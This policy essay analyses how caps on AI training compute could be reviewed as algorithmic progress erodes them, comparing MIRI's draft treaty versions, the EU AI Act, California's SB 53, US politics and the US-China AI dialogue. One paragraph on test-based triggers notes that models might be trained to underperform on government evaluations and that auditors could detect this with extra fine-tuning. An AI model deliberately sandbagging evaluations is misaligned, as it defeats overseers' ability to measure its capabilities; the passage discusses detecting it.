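Two laws in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 on frontier AI developers, contain FLOP thresholds and a way to update them, but neither caps training. Review procedures for an actual cap exist only in proposals, and the new AI dialogue between the United States and China has no power to set a cap.

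### How fast does a fixed cap weaken?

Suppose better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves as much as a run g^t times larger would have achieved at the start. A fixed cap therefore permits k times the original effective training after

t = ln(k) / ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With g = 3 and k = 2, this is 0.69 divided by 1.10, or 0.63 years. To keep the cap's effect constant, a regulator would have to divide it by g every year.

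| g | Time until a fixed cap permits twice as much | Time until it permits ten times as much | What a cap of 10^24 FLOP must fall to after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 3 months | 10 months | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^22 |

MIRI's draft treaty relies on the first row, which comes from a 2024 estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six for g, also from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of g between about three and four, one of them a guess by Amodei.

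More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many test scores into one measure of capability and compares it with each model's training compute and release date. Its central estimate is a factor of six, but its full range runs from one (no improvement) to 50. The central estimate is nine for the models that used compute most efficiently.

The last two rows come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. The median of the post's estimates is 16× per year, and the weighted average is 60×. Its author expects about 20× over the next year, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2× and 200×. The effective compute allowed under a fixed cap would double in a year at 2×, and in less than seven weeks at 200×.

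Catch-up progress is the more relevant rate for a cap set well below the frontier, because the danger is that a small legal run will reproduce a large banned model. But 60× per year is probably too high. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found it plausible that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16 to 26 times per year, but thought this overstated the improvement in methods. Some of the catch-up probably also comes from distillation, which would yield less once nobody was training larger models to copy.

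A review panel could not settle the figure from the existing evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that all these estimates rely on few observations and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change the answer by nearly a factor of ten.

### Would the limit itself slow the drift?

It might, if improvements depend on ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements and found that switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. The benefit of that switch grows with the size of the run. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the combined gain from the many smaller improvements, which help equally at every size, at less than a factor of ten. The apparently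 steady progress in algorithms may therefore come mostly from developers using more compute.

If so, a cap that stopped runs from growing would also reduce g. But the 72% figure applies to runs of about 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times smaller than MIRI's ceiling. Researchers under that ceiling could still run experiments large enough to discover methods that improve with scale. Epoch AI also suspects most of the progress comes from better data, and developers could keep improving their data if the limit allowed inference.

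MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research into better methods, which should slow the drift further. Scher and colleagues still expect some progress that nobody can effectively stop, so they would have the treaty's technical body keep measuring it.

### From drift to a review interval

The drafters first have to decide how much drift they can accept. If they would tolerate a doubling, and g, the yearly growth factor, is six, a new cap has to take effect every 4.6 months. If experts need six weeks to test models and write a report, and governments then need 30 days to vote, the experts must start work about two months after the previous change. With an annual review, what the cap allows in practice would grow sixfold between changes.

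Alternatively, the cap could fall on a fixed schedule, with reviews only to correct the rate. At g = 3 it would fall by 24% a quarter, and at g = 6 by 36%. This avoids a vote every few months, but if the assumed rate is wrong, the error compounds. If officials assumed six and the true figure was three, after three years developers could do only an eighth as much effective training as at the start. That would restrict work the drafters had considered harmless.

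If the cap falls over time, a five-month training run could also start under it and finish above it. Holding each run to the cap in force when it started would solve this, but developers would then rush to start runs just before each cut.

### Reviewing a run, a threshold or a whole treaty

A regulator may need to review one training run, the threshold that applies to all runs, or the whole agreement. MIRI's proposal covers all three and has two versions with different rules. One is the paper by Scher and colleagues, and the other is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence.

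| Decision | Scher and colleagues' version | Book website's version |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing | 30 days without a reply counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time |
| Change the threshold in an emergency | Head of the agency, for 30 days | Head of the agency, for 30 days |
| Make that change last | The United States and China must both agree | Majority vote in a 15-member council |
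| Review the whole treaty | Every three years | Every three years |
| Amend the treaty | The United States and China must both agree | No member may object |

The two versions differ most when the agency is overloaded. If it received 100 applications a month and could examine only 60, the other 40 runs would have to wait under the first version. Under *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, they could go ahead after 30 days unless the agency gave notice that it needed more time. It could do this as often as it liked, though a government could appeal against excessive delay. The 30-day rule therefore protects developers if the agency overlooks an application, but gives them little protection if the agency wants to stop them.

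Both versions have an article on technical reviews. Article XIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* version lets the agency require tests of any model trained within the limits, and agency officials run the tests. The results help decide whether to change the thresholds. Scher and colleagues would also have reviewers look for new ways to prompt old models, since a better prompt can raise a model's abilities without any training. These tests would give governments a direct measure of drift, but neither version obliges anyone to act on the results.

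Under Article III of *If Anyone Builds It*, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes. The United States and China each have a seat but no veto. With the minimum of ten members present, six could change the cap for everyone. The process is fast, but it's hard to imagine either government letting six other countries set the limit on its AI industry.

Scher and colleagues give both governments a veto, and argue that this protects the treaty from short-term pressure to loosen it. The veto does help keep the cap from being raised, but a fixed cap permits more effective training every month, so a government could also weaken the treaty by refusing to lower the cap. If one government blocked every reduction for three years, the cap would permit 27 times the original effective training at g = 3, and 216 times at g = 6.

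An automatic schedule would reverse the effect of the veto. If the cap fell every quarter unless both governments agreed to stop the reduction, deadlock would keep the treaty about as strict as at the start, provided the schedule matched the real rate of progress. Neither version includes such a rule.

Amendments to cover something new, such as inference, would be harder to pass in the version with more voters. Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires a third of all members to support considering an amendment, and any member can then reject it. Scher and colleagues would let the council amend the treaty by itself. They accept that three years between conferences may be too long for AI.

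### What should trigger an extra review?

Scheduled reviews happen even when nothing has gone wrong, which matters because drift is gradual and produces no single event that would prompt a review. But a breakthrough the day after an annual review would go unexamined for a year, so drafters also need to specify events that trigger an early review.

An incident is the most obvious trigger for a review, provided someone is required to report it. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Democratic committee leaders in the House have also asked five frontier AI companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though the request has no legal force, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. If only reported incidents trigger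 reviews, companies have a reason to classify serious incidents as minor.

A test result could also be a trigger. The AI Futures Project would have the American government measure internal models, partly with private tests, and tighten its compute rules if capabilities rose too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but the team thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumped. The project would also let the United States tighten its limit on risk if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

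Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed procedure for a suspected breach. The accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council orders an inspection, inspectors must get access within 24 hours. But the council can order one only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

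An emergency power that expires is a sensible response to any of these triggers, because officials can act before they are sure and a false alarm delays developers by only a month. Drafters should specify whether the agency head can reissue the same order when it expires. If so, a 30-day order could stay in force for years without a vote.

### Who should decide?

Legislators have the best claim to decide whether a limit should exist, but they are too slow to adjust it every few months. They could vote on renewing the law every year or two and let an agency lower the limit between votes, within a range the law sets.

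An agency can employ people who understand the tests, but it also answers to politicians. In the United States the obvious choice is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which the Trump administration has renamed twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask whether recent changes in the center's leadership and staff have reduced its capacity and independence. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

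Licensed private assessors would be harder for a president to direct but might be easier for developers to influence. How much that influence matters depends partly on how the assessors' estimates are combined. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates of a company's monthly risk. Suppose the ceiling is 1%, four assessors say 1.2%, and a fifth, who hopes for more work from the company, says 0.1%. With equal weights, the average is 0.98% and the company may continue. The median is 1.2%, which would stop it, so a rule based on the median would be harder to manipulate.

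thezvi doubts that outside audits will have much effect on a company that wants to evade them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy, and he thinks other developers could satisfy a legal requirement on paper just as easily.

If the companies decided themselves, as they might under Pachocki's common limits, they could act quickly and with the best information. Business Standard reports that Altman has endorsed Pachocki's plan. But if decisions had to be unanimous, the least careful company could block any tightening, and under majority rule the companies that were behind could vote to hold back the leader. An agreement among competitors to delay their products might also break antitrust law unless a government approved it.

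#### Could officials or incumbents misuse the power?

Officials who want to keep their power and leading developers who want no new competitors could both support renewing a limit after the danger has passed. Because the evidence about risk is weak, outsiders would struggle to prove that the limit was no longer needed.

South Africa's constitution guards against a similar danger. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but each later extension needs the votes of 60% of the National Assembly's members. No extension can last more than three months. A limit on AI training could copy this rule, so that a government would need broader support the longer the limit lasted.

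For a pause of a few months, this seems a good protection. But for a limit meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, it would let just over 40% of legislators end the limit while the danger remained. In that case, it might be better to make individual decisions harder to abuse. The law could require the same ceiling for every developer, publication of the evidence behind each change, and a right of appeal to a court. It could also bar officials from joining an AI company for several years after they leave office. These rules would make it harder to use an extension to favor one company, though they wouldn't remove the temptation to extend.

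### How Europe and California update their thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as assessing serious risks, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model trained with less compute, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

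The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes using powers given to it by EU legislators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. With g = 6, methods would improve by a factor of nearly 2.5 in those six months.

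The Commission's power to do this lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Nine months before the end, the Commission must report on how it has used the power. Legislators therefore get evidence before they have to decide, and the power doesn't lapse if they take no action.

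California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but the legislature has to pass a new law to change them.

The first recommendation will be timely, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models seem to fall below California's threshold. At g = 3, a training run of 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 would achieve about four times as much as one in September 2025, when the governor signed the law.

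Neither law could enforce a training cap without changes. The Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but the Act gives it no power to stop the developer from training a larger one. A regulator who wanted to cap training could still start with the two laws' definitions and reports.

### Who could impose a limit in the United States?

Congress could renew a limit, with the president's signature. The Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 will be too small to override a veto, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause on advanced AI development to be the top priority on the new Congress's first day. President Trump has since written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", MeriTalk reports.

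Supporters could attach a limit to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defense bill or the government's budget. According to National Law Review, this is one of the few routes for AI bills without broad Republican support, but many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. It rates bipartisan measures on children's safety and chip exports as the most likely to pass.

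A limit that expires quickly would give the president even more influence. If Congress passed a one-year limit in 2027, each renewal before he leaves office in January 2029 would need his signature. Congress also can't copy the European system, in which either legislative body can block a change made by the Commission. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. An American agency that could adjust a cap would therefore be freer from legislators than the Commission is, so the original law would need to limit its discretion more tightly.

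The president already has some relevant powers. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials have since used export controls to restrict access to finished models. Whether a president could use such powers to cap training within the United States is an open legal question, and Trump opposes doing so. His June 2026 order on frontier models sets up only a voluntary framework.

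State legislatures could also set a cap. The new Congress is much less likely to override state AI laws, but the Justice Department has a task force that challenges them in court. A state cap would probably face a lawsuit immediately, and a developer might try to avoid the cap by moving its training elsewhere.

The new majorities can still do some of the preparation. Committee chairs can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement, and could ask developers for the dates and sizes of their training runs. That information would help a later Congress set a cap and decide how often to review it.

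### What can the US-China dialogue decide?

President Trump and President Xi established the dialogue at their Washington summit in late September 2026. Its stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

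Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expects the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge. That could eventually help with joint reviews, since governments that test models differently will disagree about whether a threshold needs to change.

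On 19 November the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on training. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

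Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to notify each other of incidents but not to govern AI together. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that before the countries can notify each other, both governments need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents, and then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

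A council reviewing a shared training limit would also need figures on each country's chips and training runs. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
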